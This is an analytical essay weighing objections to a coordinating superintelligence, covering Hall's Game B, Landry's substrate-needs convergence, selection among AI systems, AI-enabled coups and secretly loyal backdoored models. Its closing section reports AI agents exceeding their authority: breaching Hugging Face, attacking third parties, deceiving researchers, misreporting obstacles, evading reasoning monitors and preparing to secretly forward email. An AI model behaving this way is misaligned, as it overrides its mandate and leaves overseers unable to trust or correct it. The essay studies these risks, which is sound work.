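If wisdom requires perceiving the whole without symbols, a language model may lack it by definition, but it wouldn't follow that its decisions would be worse than a person's. It would be just as hard to show that a particular president or chief executive could perceive the whole in this way. Schmachtenberger himself says that people can never do it properly, and that knowing this keeps them from being dangerous.

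Schmachtenberger also says that the global market already behaves like a superintelligence serving narrow goals. If so, a central AI only has to be wiser than today's markets and governments to be an improvement, and he offers no evidence that it couldn't be.

Without a good test, much depends on who has the burden of proof. Yudkowsky's safety rule was to trust nothing until you have seen that it works better than you do. Under that rule, the people who want to give an AI irrevocable power have to show that it is wise enough, and Schmachtenberger doesn't have to show that it isn't.

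## Jordan Hall's Game B objection that AI cannot be aligned with humanity

Schmachtenberger doubts that anyone is fit to choose goals for a superintelligence. Jordan Hall goes further and says that humanity isn't the kind of thing anyone could align an AI with. He made this argument in a February 2025 episode of The Jim Rutt Show, *Jordan Hall on AI, the Commons, and the Church*. Rutt agreed with some of it and resisted the rest. Hall, who became a Christian after the early days of Game B, makes his case in religious terms.

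### Souls, communities and societies

Hall begins with the public debate about who should govern AI. Some people want the market to do it and others want the state to, and both sides assume these are the only candidates. Hall says the commons is a third, older and more basic than either. He uses the word to mean the shared way of life that once governed resources such as fishing grounds, rather than the resources themselves. People who lived that way had no need of a word for it. He thinks the farmland that medieval English villagers held in common was one of its last remnants. He treats "the commons" and "the church" as two names for the same thing.

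Hall says that people can align an AI only with something that has a soul. In his view, individuals have souls, but humanity is an abstraction and has none, at least so far.

Rutt objected that Aristotle understood the soul as the organising principle of a living thing, and asked why a society, which also has feedback loops that hold it together, shouldn't have a soul too. Hall replied that Rutt was confusing society with community. Members of a community come together, through shared practices, under something they all place highest. Hall calls this process communion and the people who take part in it a church. A society is what remains when a community loses its common allegiance and carries on by rules and procedures. Hall gives the example of the ancient Athenians, who believed that their city belonged to Athena. If they came to think that it belonged to a government representing a collection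 of individuals, its soul would be gone, though they might not notice for a long time.

Hall therefore accepts that people could, in principle, align an AI with a real community, or even with humanity if the whole species first came into communion. He doesn't expect that communion to happen in time. Rutt guessed it would take a hundred years, with luck.

This is why Hall calls the technical approach to alignment a category mistake. Procedures hold a society together, but its members still have conflicting aims. Engineers who try to align an AI with society by technique are using a method that has already failed to align people. Hall wants people and AIs to relate as members of a community do, and he doesn't think any technique can bring that about. A superintelligence that reliably left people alive and free would solve the problem that worries Soares, but it would not create the community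 Hall wants.

### Lords, knights and an emperor

Hall thinks the state and the market both become idols when people serve them as ends in themselves. He calls the idolized market Mammon and the idolized state Moloch. His example of Moloch is the argument that the United States must invest $500 billion in AI because otherwise China will win.

Hall thinks AI is more dangerous than most technologies because it helps people make more of it, even if it can't redesign itself. If AI lets a programmer do 3,000 hours of work in 1,000, she can spend some of the saved time improving AI, and the next version might make her ten times as fast. Money also drives this cycle. A programmer who uses a cheap AI service loses work to one who pays for a better service, so he has to upgrade too, and the payments fund the next model.

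Hall expects power to concentrate among the people closest to this loop, such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman, while everyone else loses it. He expects those who stay in the contest to gradually discard every value that doesn't bring them more intelligence or power.

Rutt suggested calling this neo-feudalism. The lords control the resources, the knights can afford tools that make them a hundred times as productive, the yeomen have tools that triple their output, and everyone else is on welfare. Hall thought the comparison was too kind to the new lords. A medieval king received loyalty from his vassals but also owed it to God, so when he plundered his peasants, everyone knew he was breaking an oath, even if he got away with it. The new lords would have sworn no oath and would keep a yeoman only while he was useful.

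Rutt then raised the possibility of a singleton, in which the first lord to get a superintelligence might subjugate all the others, or the AI might replace the lord. Hall found this plausible but said it hardly mattered whether an oligarchy, an emperor or a machine ended up in control. He thinks that any order run by algorithm, without communion, decays into what he calls entropy, and that people would end up either dead or no longer themselves. His illustration goes from a small-town café whose owner knows everyone by name to a chain store in Manhattan where customers avoid one another's eyes, the server forgets their names, and the cup holds mostly syrup.

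The café illustration doesn't help Hall's case against a singleton much. Commercial competition turned the first café into the second, and Alexander's Gardener would end that kind of competition, so it could leave the friendly café alone. Hall's only reason to think it would ruin the café is a general claim that algorithmic orders decay, for which he gives no mechanism. His stronger objection to a Gardener is that its builders would have nothing to align it with.

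### An AI for each person

Hall believes that individuals have souls, so he wants each of them to have what he calls an intimate AI. It would run on hardware that its owner keeps and controls, with a biometric lock, and would learn from the owner's life and relationships.

He thinks ordinary people could afford this because copying an advance in AI costs perhaps a thousandth as much as making it. Some of his friends were already running R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on their own large computer. He also thinks people would prefer it, because every company will have much the same public training data, so an AI with intimate knowledge of one person would serve that person better than a general model could, even at writing software. It could also screen calls and messages for fraud.

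The second part of this is doubtful. Knowing a chemist's habits and friendships would help an AI plan her week, but it wouldn't help much with designing a molecule. Hall needs the personal AI to be nearly as strong as the big companies' systems, because a weaker one couldn't protect its owner from them.

An intimate AI would also have to change the person who owns it, because nobody can align an AI with a person whose values contradict one another. It would act as a coach, helping people see what they value and where they fall short. Hall compares this with church. After he and his partner were baptised, a friend told them that they were living in sin because they weren't properly married. He accepted the rebuke because he trusted that she was helping him live by values he had professed. He expects people with this kind of integrity, and their AIs, to start cooperating voluntarily.

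In a later essay, *The Great Transition*, Hall proposes an economic network along these lines, which he calls the Divine Economy. A shared, open-source AI would give small businesses the accounting, legal and marketing skills that only large firms could once afford, and each member's improvements would benefit everyone. His example is a 25-year-old churchgoer with a window-washing business. After eighteen months of steady growth in his records, an investor's AI finds him, and the investor puts in $10,000 once he hears what the church knows about him.

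Hall wants churches to anchor the network because he thinks a company's platform would eventually exploit its users. Church members already know one another, and their elders could notice cheating or distress without much of a hierarchy. But he told Rutt that AI will always have something like a priesthood and that the present one is bad. He thinks better priests might come from the people who joined OpenAI early because they wanted to build something good.

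### Rutt's secular version

Game B doesn't depend on Hall's theology. On *The Jim Rutt Show*, Rutt credits Hall with first using the terms "Game A" and "Game B" in their present sense, but Rutt came to the subject from business and complexity science, as he explains in *In Search of the 5th Attractor* (2017). In *EP 332 Worldviews*, Rutt says he rejected religion at eleven after looking into the world's faiths at the library. Rowson recalls in *howdy on the other side* that Game B was Rutt's "fifth attractor" and that neo-feudalism was among the four worse futures. Rowson also lists a definition of a Game B system as one that people join freely and that outcompetes exploitative systems because it is more attractive.

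In his conversation with Hall, Rutt worried mainly that AI speeds up Game A, which he already thought was heading for disaster. He doubted that superintelligence was as close as many people claimed, though he believed it would come.

Rutt also offered Hall a counterexample. A group of up to 150 people could agree on a short list of principles, the first being to increase human well-being while leaving enough of nature for it to flourish. They would treat the list as a hypothesis and change it if it worked badly. Other groups would try other lists and share what they learned, an approach Rutt called coherent pluralism. Hall answered that this was a religion too, because the first aim plays the same role for the group that Athena played for Athens. Rutt partly accepted the comparison but insisted that his principles were provisional.

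Rutt liked the idea of intimate AI, which resembled software agents that he and Hall had discussed in 2013, and he often told his listeners that filtering the internet for people was a trillion-dollar opportunity. But he came to think that one person with one AI was the wrong unit, and he preferred a network that linked each person's AI to other AIs and people that the person trusted. Hall replied that the individual has to come first, because a network can't be ethical unless its members are. Rutt also asked whether any of this could happen quickly enough to prevent an oligarchy or a singleton. Hall thought a team could release a first product within a year, but he called the question of whether people would choose it a spiritual one.

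### The argument without the soul

If principles that 150 people wrote for themselves can give them a soul, Hall's "soul" is close to the organising principle that Rutt took from Aristotle. In secular terms, a group has a soul if it has a settled way of deciding between its members' conflicting aims. Hall's premise is then hard to deny, because an AI can't do what a group wants if nothing settles what the group wants. But a country with a working constitution also has a settled way of deciding, and Hall says that a society has no soul. To keep his sharp line between community and society, he has to require more than an organising principle, and for that he still needs the religious premise.

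Around 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem that sounds like a secular version of Hall's claim. It covers rules that turn any set of rankings, made by two or more people over at least three options, into one consistent ranking for the group. Arrow required that the group rank A above B whenever everyone does, and that its ranking of A against B depend only on how people rank those two. He proved that the only rules that meet these conditions always follow the same person, whatever everyone else prefers.

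The theorem doesn't support Hall's distinction between community and society, since it applies to a congregation as much as to eight billion people. The voting puzzle can even arise within one person, if a woman compares three jobs by pay, interest and closeness to her family, and the first beats the second on two of these criteria, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. She can resolve it by deciding how much pay she would give up to live near her family.

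Arrow's conditions rule out that kind of weighing, because a ranking doesn't show how strongly anyone prefers A to B. An AI that measured the strength of wishes could do the weighing for everyone, but somebody would have to decide how to compare one person's strong wish with another's. The woman has every right to make trade-offs within her own life, but nobody has an equally clear right to trade her wishes against a stranger's. This is a good reason to find alignment with a person less troubling than alignment with humanity, and it doesn't depend on people having souls. However, it shows only that alignment with humanity is contentious, while Hall claims that it is impossible.

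Part of what Hall says about communion also holds up. Arrow's theorem covers rules that must handle every possible mix of opinions. Majority voting always gives a consistent ranking if an odd number of voters all arrange the options on the same scale, say from the strictest limits on AI to the loosest, and each likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. Shared practices might bring people to see a question in the same way, and so might a long negotiation between diplomats of different religions or none.

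The theorem also allows an AI to act on what everyone wants, and an AI that enforced only a treaty between the two laboratories wouldn't need to know humanity's view of anything else. Hall's objection is therefore strong against a Gardener that arranges all of life, and much weaker against a narrow enforcer.

### Personal AIs in the same traps

Even if the head of each laboratory has a perfectly loyal AI, racing still gives each head a higher payoff whatever the rival does. If each head wants the highest payoff, each AI will recommend racing, so aligning AIs with individuals does not remove the trap.

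Hall answers that the AI will make its owner a better person. The improvement would have to be large, because the owner would need to care about his rival's payoff more than two thirds as much as his own. Some friends and fellow believers probably do care that much. But Hall expects people to pay for intimate AI because it is more useful to them, and someone who wants to race will find an AI without a conscience more useful. So will the few people who, in Bostrom's argument, would destroy civilisation if they could.

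A church can also exclude people who behave badly. A window washer who cheats his investor may lose his customers, credit and friends, since they are all in one town. Exclusion is a weaker threat to a laboratory. If its dealings with the rest of the world were worth 10 points and it gained 2 points by racing against a cautious rival, exclusion would outweigh that gain only if the network controlled more than a fifth of those dealings. Hall hopes for 230 million participants, about 3% of the world's population, though they would probably account for a larger share of its spending if most were American.

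Communities can also be rivals. Rutt admitted that going beyond 150 people is much harder, and eight billion people in groups of that size would form about 53 million groups, any of which might compete for land or energy. Athens, Hall's model community, fought Sparta for most of 27 years, even though Sparta also had a temple to Athena.

Hall would reply that trust can spread between groups. In a companion essay quoted in the forum thread *Jordan Hall & The Great Transition*, he calls pistis, a Greek word for faith or trust, "the only mechanism that enables scalable coordination without centralized control." The blogger Wayne Horkan argues in *The Great Transition… or the Great Integration?* that centralized control tends to return. Anyone could publish on the early web, yet a few companies came to dominate search, social networking and shopping. He expects the same to happen with trust, because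 whoever runs the system that identifies trustworthy people will have power over them. Horkan grants that open models and personal AI could limit this. Hall's refusal to build a commercial platform also helps, but somebody must still maintain the shared software and records. If jobs and loans depended on a church's good opinion, people would have a motive to gain control over its elders. One reader of *The Great Transition* asked why the church would be less corrupt than governments or corporations, and which church Hall meant.

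Another complaint in the forum thread is that the network serves enterprising people in the right kind of congregation and leaves everyone else in a system that Hall describes as dying. Someone else replied that every institution has insiders and outsiders. That is a reasonable defence of a church or a credit union, but it helps less with an arms race between American and Chinese laboratories, because their staff mostly don't belong to the same church or to any church.

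## Forrest Landry's objection that even an aligned superintelligence would not stay safe

Hall thinks nobody can align an AI with humanity. Forrest Landry, whose ideas about technology and evolution influenced Schmachtenberger, argues that even an aligned superintelligence wouldn't stay safe. He claims that a superintelligence that maintained itself might start with exactly the right goals, and its machinery would still end up making the Earth uninhabitable. He and his collaborators call this substrate-needs convergence. They claim that self-sustaining machinery drifts towards the conditions its substrate (the material it is made of) needs, and that living things can't survive those conditions.

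Others have written more accessible versions. Remmelt Ellen, who calls Landry his mentor, sets out the argument in *The Control Problem*. Will Petillo divides it into nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), without saying whether he believes it.

### A population of parts

The argument concerns machinery that can keep running without people. Ellen's example is a corporation or an economy that has automated everything, from mines and chemical plants to chip factories and assembly lines. Today's language models don't qualify, because people build and repair the computers they run on. Alexander's Gardener probably would, since a ruler that relied on human workers would be vulnerable to a strike.

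Every part of such a system wears out, so the system has to make replacements. It is therefore a changing population of chips, robots, factories and programs, and the replacements won't all be identical to what they replace. Petillo lists several ways differences can arise. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a program, the AI can learn new code from its surroundings, hardware can be made slightly differently, and working parts can do something new when the AI connects them in a new way.

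Some of these differences affect how long a part lasts or how often the system copies it. Suppose a program that manages spare parts at one factory learns to order them a little early. The factory stops less often, so the AI copies the program to other sites, and each uses slightly more metal, power and land than it needs, though no single order looks wrong. If thousands of such differences arise, the ones that lead to more machinery become more common because more machinery carries them.

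Petillo adds that the AI's goals could change in the same way. At first, the AI might want to grow while still caring about people. But parts devoted entirely to growth spread faster than parts that also pursue other goals, so the older goals would disappear over time.

Landry next argues that what suits machines harms living things. Roman Yen, who summarises one of Landry's dialogues in *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, says that reactions among carbon compounds mostly happen between −100 and 500 °C, and reactions among silica compounds between 500 and 3,000 °C. Living things need oxygen and water, which can rust machines. Plants and animals also return their atoms to one another, but machines don't, because nothing eats them. Ellen thinks heat and pressure are misleading examples, because an AI could easily measure and control them. He worries more about countless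 subtler conditions that machine parts might come to need and that the AI couldn't track.

The temperatures are less alarming than they look, because factories already melt silicon at over 1,400 °C with people working nearby, and most of the heat stays in the furnace. The danger comes from scale. People now use roughly 20 trillion watts, which adds about 0.04 watts of heat to each square metre of the Earth. If machines increased this by 2.3% a year, using fuels rather than sunlight, which would have warmed the planet anyway, the waste heat would grow about tenfold every century. After 300 years it alone would warm the Earth by about 10 °C, and after 400 years almost nothing could live here. Endless growth would therefore be enough to kill everyone, even without any subtle poison, but any competent AI would see this coming.

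Petillo's best argument for this step is that people have a reason to stop damaging nature because they would die without it. An AI on a different substrate lacks that reason, so it would protect living things only if it cared about them.

### What an agent plans and what survives

AI researchers more often worry about instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a planner reasons to gather resources and power. In Ellen's example, an AI builds more computers to predict the future better. It represents the extra computers as a step towards its goal and chooses them for that reason.

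Substrate-needs convergence doesn't require anyone to choose anything. In the factory example, the early orders spread because of their effects, much as drug resistance spreads among bacteria. Better goals might stop an AI that gathers power because it plans to, since an AI that cared about people would consider how its expansion affected them. But better goals don't directly stop substrate-needs convergence, because it doesn't depend on the AI's goals.

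This is why Landry's argument threatens the case for a benevolent singleton in particular. Alexander wanted a Gardener because it would end competition, and Bostrom counted control over evolution among the advantages of a singleton. If Landry is right, a singleton without rivals would still contain competition among its own parts.

### The reply that a singleton could stop it

A commenter under *The Control Problem* replies that an aligned and very intelligent singleton would notice that it was in danger of drifting in this way, wouldn't want to, and would do something else. Conditions on Earth would then depend on its decisions instead of on selection. It could also design a successor with enough error correction that the successor's copies would almost never become corrupted, and this successor would then run the world.

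Selection needs parts that differ in ways they pass on, and time for the better spreaders to multiply. A singleton could work against both conditions. Computers already copy data very accurately. If an AI kept five copies of its goals, and each had a one in a million chance of corruption between checks, the chance that three or more were corrupted in the same interval would be about one in a hundred quadrillion, provided the failures were independent. The AI could also decide centrally which designs its factories build, which would keep a fast-spreading part from multiplying.

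Ellen answers that error correction works well for stored bits but does little to prevent errors at higher levels. A program can be copied perfectly and still do harm in a situation its designers never considered. He points to research on hidden triggers in neural networks, which an attacker can plant so that a model misbehaves only on certain inputs. In some cases, even an inspector who can see the whole model can't feasibly find one such input. An AI that has to learn will also keep changing, even if the file containing its goals stays the same.

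Landry also thinks the monitoring can't keep up. It takes several pieces of code to work out the effects of one, and the monitoring code has effects of its own, which need monitoring too. A larger AI has more parts and many more interactions among them.

This would be decisive if a controller had to follow every effect, but a thermostat keeps a room warm without following any molecules. Yen replies that nobody can know in advance which effects matter, because small ones can grow into large ones. Petillo frames the question well with two physical systems. The movements of gas molecules average out, so engineers can predict the pressure in a tank. But when three bodies orbit one another, a small measurement error grows until a long-range forecast is useless.

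Even in the second case, an unpredictable system may still be controllable. Navigators steer spacecraft among the Sun, Earth and Moon by correcting the course as they go, so they need accurate predictions only up to the next correction. Ellen accepts that alignment has to work like this, as a loop in which the AI senses events, compares them with its values and makes corrections. He objects that some effects would grow out of control between corrections. That may be true, depending on how fast the effects grow and how often the AI checks.

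### Competition inside a single ruler

Ellen responds to the point that a singleton has no competitors by arguing that the distinction between one agent and many does not hold for machines. A robot can swap its limbs, a model can grow, and programs can copy themselves to distant computers, so there is no fixed body whose parts survive or perish together.

He compares this with toxoplasma, a parasite that removes infected rats' fear of the smell of cats. A cat eats the rat, and the parasite reproduces in the cat. The rat is far more intelligent than the parasite but can't detect or remove it. Ellen admits that the comparison has a crucial flaw, because a new part in an AI needn't harm its host and might help the whole system survive and spread. The rules that protect people would then be the burden, since they hold the machinery back without helping it reproduce. He likens those rules to a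 faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria, and he expects selection to remove them.

Landry doesn't adequately support that last step. In a world of rival AIs, one that spent a tenth of its resources protecting people might lose to one that didn't. A singleton has no such rival, so the rules could disappear only if parts of it that ignored them outgrew the rest, despite its efforts to prevent this.

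Petillo uses cancer to show that this can happen. The immune system destroys most dangerous cells, but some survive and kill the body. He leaves open whether an AI would do better because it is intelligent or worse because it is large and complicated. Size alone doesn't settle the question, since elephants have many times as many cells as people yet seem to die of cancer less often, partly because they carry extra copies of a gene that suppresses tumours. A singleton would have to do much better than a body, because a herd survives the death of one elephant, but there would be no other singleton to survive if the first one failed.

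### How much control would be enough

Ellen says that all control is incomplete, and that the main crux of the argument is whether the control available exceeds the control required. Since this compares two quantities, a simple model helps show what the answer depends on.

Suppose one part in a million has a feature that makes it multiply 1% faster than the others each generation, and a generation lasts a month. Every month, the AI finds and removes a fixed share of these parts.

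| Share removed each month | Time until they are half of all parts |
|---|---|
| None | 116 years |
| 0.5% | 233 years |
| 0.9% | About 1,270 years |
| 1% | Never |

In this model, the AI can keep the spreading parts rare without perfect control, even though new ones keep appearing, as long as it removes them slightly faster than they multiply. If each month one ordinary part in a million turned into a spreader and the AI removed 5% of the spreaders, there would be about 25 of them per million parts at any time. A commenter under Petillo's post makes the same objection, arguing that some error is almost inevitable but that small errors won't necessarily build up until the whole system fails. The commenter adds that people already run some systems with very low failure rates.

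Ellen's strongest answer is that inspection selects for whatever it misses. Suppose one spreader in a thousand looks normal to the AI. If the AI removes all the others at once, the hidden ones start at one part in a billion and still become half of all parts after 174 years. Catching 99.9% of the spreaders delays that outcome by only 58 years.

The effects of the hidden parts would still be hard to hide. An AI could notice that it had far more factories than planned, or that the air was changing, without knowing which parts were at fault. It could then stop building. The harder case is damage that nobody thinks to measure until living things start dying. People were in roughly that position with the ozone layer, and after scientists discovered the damage, governments agreed to phase out most of the chemicals responsible. An AI that cared about people would have a motive to do the same, and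 it would probably have better instruments.

Whether an AI could keep control therefore depends on how much faster the spreaders multiply, how long a generation lasts, how many escape inspection, and how much harm they do before anyone notices. Landry estimates that selection among machine parts would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in under 500 years. Ellen says it would happen this quickly because the machines would start with ready-made functions, copy code almost without moving matter, and reproduce hardware in days to months. Ellen adds that they would need conditions much further from today's than living things do. These are reasons to expect faster selection than in biology, but Ellen doesn't show how they lead to 500 years. In the simple model, raising the share removed each month from 0.9% to 1% changes the answer from about thirteen centuries to never.

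### Whether Landry has a proof

Landry presents his conclusion as a certainty. In March 2023, he said on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 181*) that general AI was guaranteed to be misaligned with the interests of people and all other life. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the theory, describes safe general AI as impossible in principle and not building it as the only protection.

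Part of Landry's case rests on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. He asked Rutt to imagine a message from an alien civilisation that might contain something like a computer virus, and an algorithm that must decide whether it is safe to read. Under the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Rutt asked whether this ruled out a general test for alignment with humanity, and Landry agreed that it did.

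The theorem doesn't rule out narrower tests. It is easy to prove, for example, that a program that only adds two numbers will always stop. An AI could refuse to run new code unless the code came with a proof that it was safe, much as Dalrymple wants the members of his coalition to prove things to one another. It would reject many harmless programs, but it wouldn't have to accept a dangerous one. Such a proof would only be as good as its assumptions about the physical world, which can be more or less accurate.

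Yen responds that nobody could restrict a general AI to programs that people know how to check, because he defines such an AI as having no limits on its decisions. A commenter named Linda found this definition odd and saw no strong reason to build an AI like that. Her objection seems right. The definition makes it trivially true that nobody can limit such an AI, but nothing follows about an AI that people designed with limits.

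Landry told Rutt that there are several other ways to reach the same result. Safety requires knowing an AI's inputs completely and accurately, modeling its inner workings, predicting its outputs, comparing them with a standard, and preventing the bad ones. He says none of these is always possible. The same is true of aircraft and power stations, yet people run both safely enough. Landry has to show that control of an AI must fall short of what is needed, and Rice's theorem can't establish that.

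The dialogue that Yen summarises also depends on a claim about motives. People could survive only behind a barrier that kept the machines' environment away from theirs, and the machines would have to maintain it without a gap forever. Yen argues that they would have no reason to, because humans could offer them nothing in exchange, whether labour, intelligence or reproduction. Linda pointed out that this restates the ordinary alignment problem, since an AI that already cared about people would need nothing in exchange.

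In a reply to her, someone who appears to be Landry says that two agents can stay aligned only as far as they share a metabolism, meaning a way of getting and using energy. This is hard to believe as it stands. Lions and hyenas eat much the same food, which is a large part of why they fight. A shared metabolism can give two creatures the same needs without making either care about the other.

When a reader asked for the proof of the crucial premise, Ellen didn't supply one. He answered that the formal reasoning uses an unfamiliar language, so people have to understand the argument's overall structure first. He wants them to spend at least a fifth as much time on it as he spends explaining it. Correct and mistaken impossibility proofs alike can be hard to follow and may meet resistance from insiders, so others can't tell which kind this is until they can check the reasoning.

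Anders Sandberg, a futures researcher who used to work with Bostrom at Oxford, was one of the few who took the time. Ellen reports three long calls with Sandberg and Linda, and Petillo used a conversation with him as a source. Ellen praises Sandberg's patience, but that doesn't mean he accepts the conclusion. He has kept working on the subject, and in June 2025 he was due to join Landry and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at a meeting in Louisville. *Limits to Control Workshop* describes the meeting as an attempt to map what control can and can't do. The workshop's reading list included a forthcoming paper on the limits of control by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron, and another by Richard Everheart on a logical framework.

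So even supporters were still working on the formal case more than two years after Landry spoke of a guarantee. *Limits to Control*, a page that defines the new field, lists the field's aims as discovering and verifying fundamental limits, the ways AI might drift beyond them, and the impossibility theorems that follow. Until someone proves such a theorem, substrate-needs convergence is best regarded as a plausible scenario with an unusually confident conclusion. Petillo's version is more convincing because he claims only that the scenario is plausible.

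Ellen compares alignment researchers with people who kept trying to build perpetual motion machines, and notes that the funder Open Philanthropy bet tens of millions of dollars on research that assumes the alignment problem has a solution. He suggests spending a few million to find out whether it does. That would make sense even for someone who gave Landry a one in twenty chance of being right.

### Selection among companies and states

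Other researchers have raised similar worries without claiming that a single aligned AI must fail. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that selection acts on any population whose members vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. He says AI agents will fit that description because companies and armies will copy and adapt whichever agents serve them best. He expects competition to favour agents that replace human workers, deceive people and gain power. His remedies include designing AIs' motives better, limiting what AIs can do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

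Hendrycks's premises are easier to observe than Landry's, since companies already release many versions of their models and drop the ones that customers don't want. But his argument depends on competition among developers, so it is a reason to want a Gardener, while Landry's would rule one out.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without any AI trying to seize it. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes, and people have less power to make them. Problems in one area can then worsen those in another, for instance when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to change the law.

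This resembles Petillo's point that people protect nature because they depend on it. In both cases, the stronger party currently shows restraint because it needs the weaker one, and automation removes that need. A strong and well-meaning ruler might reverse the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, for example by guaranteeing people an income and a vote whether or not anyone needed their work. Landry, however, denies that such a ruler would stay well-meaning.

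If Landry were right, his argument would apply just as strongly to a world with many superintelligences. A network of companies that had automated every mine and factory would also be self-sustaining machinery, with competition between the companies as well as among their parts. Someone who rejects the Gardener for Landry's reasons therefore can't choose decentralised superintelligence instead, and has to stop machines from becoming self-sufficient at all.

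That condition allows for a weaker coordinating AI. If people still made its chips, supplied its power and repaired it, they would decide which parts it got, and selection would have to act through their choices. An AI that enforced a treaty might work under those terms, although it would depend on whoever controlled its supplies.

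## Could a coordinating AI hold power without being captured?

A coordinating AI could go wrong whether or not it depended on people for its supplies. People might seize it and use it for themselves, its own goals might prove bad, or it might start well and decay because nothing competes with it. Researchers have run experiments on hidden control of AI models, and in 2026 AI systems exceeded their authority in a series of incidents, but the case for decay still rests mostly on history and argument.

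### Seizing the machine

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. In it, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could do the work of the soldiers and officials who can end a coup by refusing to cooperate. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez more bluntly that whoever controls all the AIs "does not need humans".

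Davidson and his co-authors worry about leaders who replace their staff with AIs loyal only to them, AIs that hide whom they serve, and small groups with sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking. Their remedies include rules against AIs that serve one person's power, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing the strongest capabilities among several parties.

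Shared control is hard to combine with a Gardener, which works only because it is stronger than everyone else. It is easier to combine with an AI that enforces a treaty, since two rival governments could each hold a veto over changes to the AI. But the vetoes would be useless if the AI had secretly served one of the governments from the start.

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) define a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The actor might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. They say that people can already train such loyalties into models that anyone can download, and that audits limited to a model's inputs and outputs can miss them. They also mention a widely deployed model that systematically consulted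 one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is much less serious than a coup, but it shows how one individual's opinions can get into a product.

Some secret loyalties are much easier to find than others. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a range from a fixed trigger with a fixed response to a model that judges for itself when and how to help its principal. If the trigger occurs in one request in a million and auditors try 100,000 random requests, they have about a 10% chance of seeing it. A model that constantly looked for ways to help would be more useful to an aspiring dictator, but it would leave more evidence. Auditors could ask it the same question about a hundred politicians and see whether it favored one.

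Kwon and colleagues think a secret loyalty is easier to defend against than misalignment in general, because it has to benefit somebody in particular. They give much better evidence that secret loyalties are a serious problem than that the problem can be addressed. The second claim so far rests on a research programme that others have yet to carry out.

Audits also need an independent auditor. The American think tank FAI points out that a government evaluating models has the means and the motive to give them secret loyalties. FAI wants an evaluator outside the executive branch, so that the AIs officials use are loyal to the law. A country can arrange this because it has courts and a legislature. If an AI ruled the world, any auditor would be within its reach, and Schmachtenberger's premise that nobody can check the strongest power would be most convincing.

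The easiest time to capture such a system is therefore before it is powerful. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that security staff at the leading laboratories assume Chinese intelligence has already broken in and could take whatever it wanted. A thief with a copy wouldn't control the original, but could train the copy to serve the thief, and the world would then have two similar systems instead of one. An intruder who could tamper with training might do worse, because a loyalty planted in one AI would be in every copy of it. Kokotajlo expects a few companies to run perhaps a million copies each of their best AIs, so that about ten minds decide almost everything.

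### Whether AI systems keep to their authority

A coordinating AI would have to stay within its authority even when going further would help it do its job. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as web browsers) repeatedly failed to stay within theirs on a much smaller scale.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a security test. OpenAI called the agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several warning signs beforehand. In August, Stanciuc's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had seen OpenAI and Anthropic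 agents take unauthorised actions in its own tests. California later sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general alleging that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

The British institute also ran simulations to see whether a model given a security task would attack third parties outside the task's scope. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests. Some of this rise may reflect greater skill, because a weaker model can attempt an attack and fail. But the institute found that Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning and carried on anyway. It overstepped much less when the testers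 told it that anything not listed was out of bounds.

That result is only partly encouraging for a treaty enforcer. Clear instructions help, but nobody could list every permitted action for an AI that had to catch inventive cheats for decades. An enforcer that exceeded its mandate to enforce the treaty more thoroughly would make the same mistake as these agents.

At the end of September, OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and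 resumed after cutting off their internet access. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

Both sides can use this episode. A company in a fierce commercial race found that a model behaved badly and gave up a release, which Schmachtenberger's account of competition would not predict. Yet the replacement wasn't clearly more trustworthy than the model already on sale. In OpenAI's safety report, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

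Newer models haven't behaved worse in every setting. Financial Express also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many of the more serious misalignment warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A model can evidently improve at everyday work while getting worse in the rarer situations where staying within its authority matters most.

Attempts to make a model safer can go wrong too. In November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had prepared to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never did so. OpenAI suspected that the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read.

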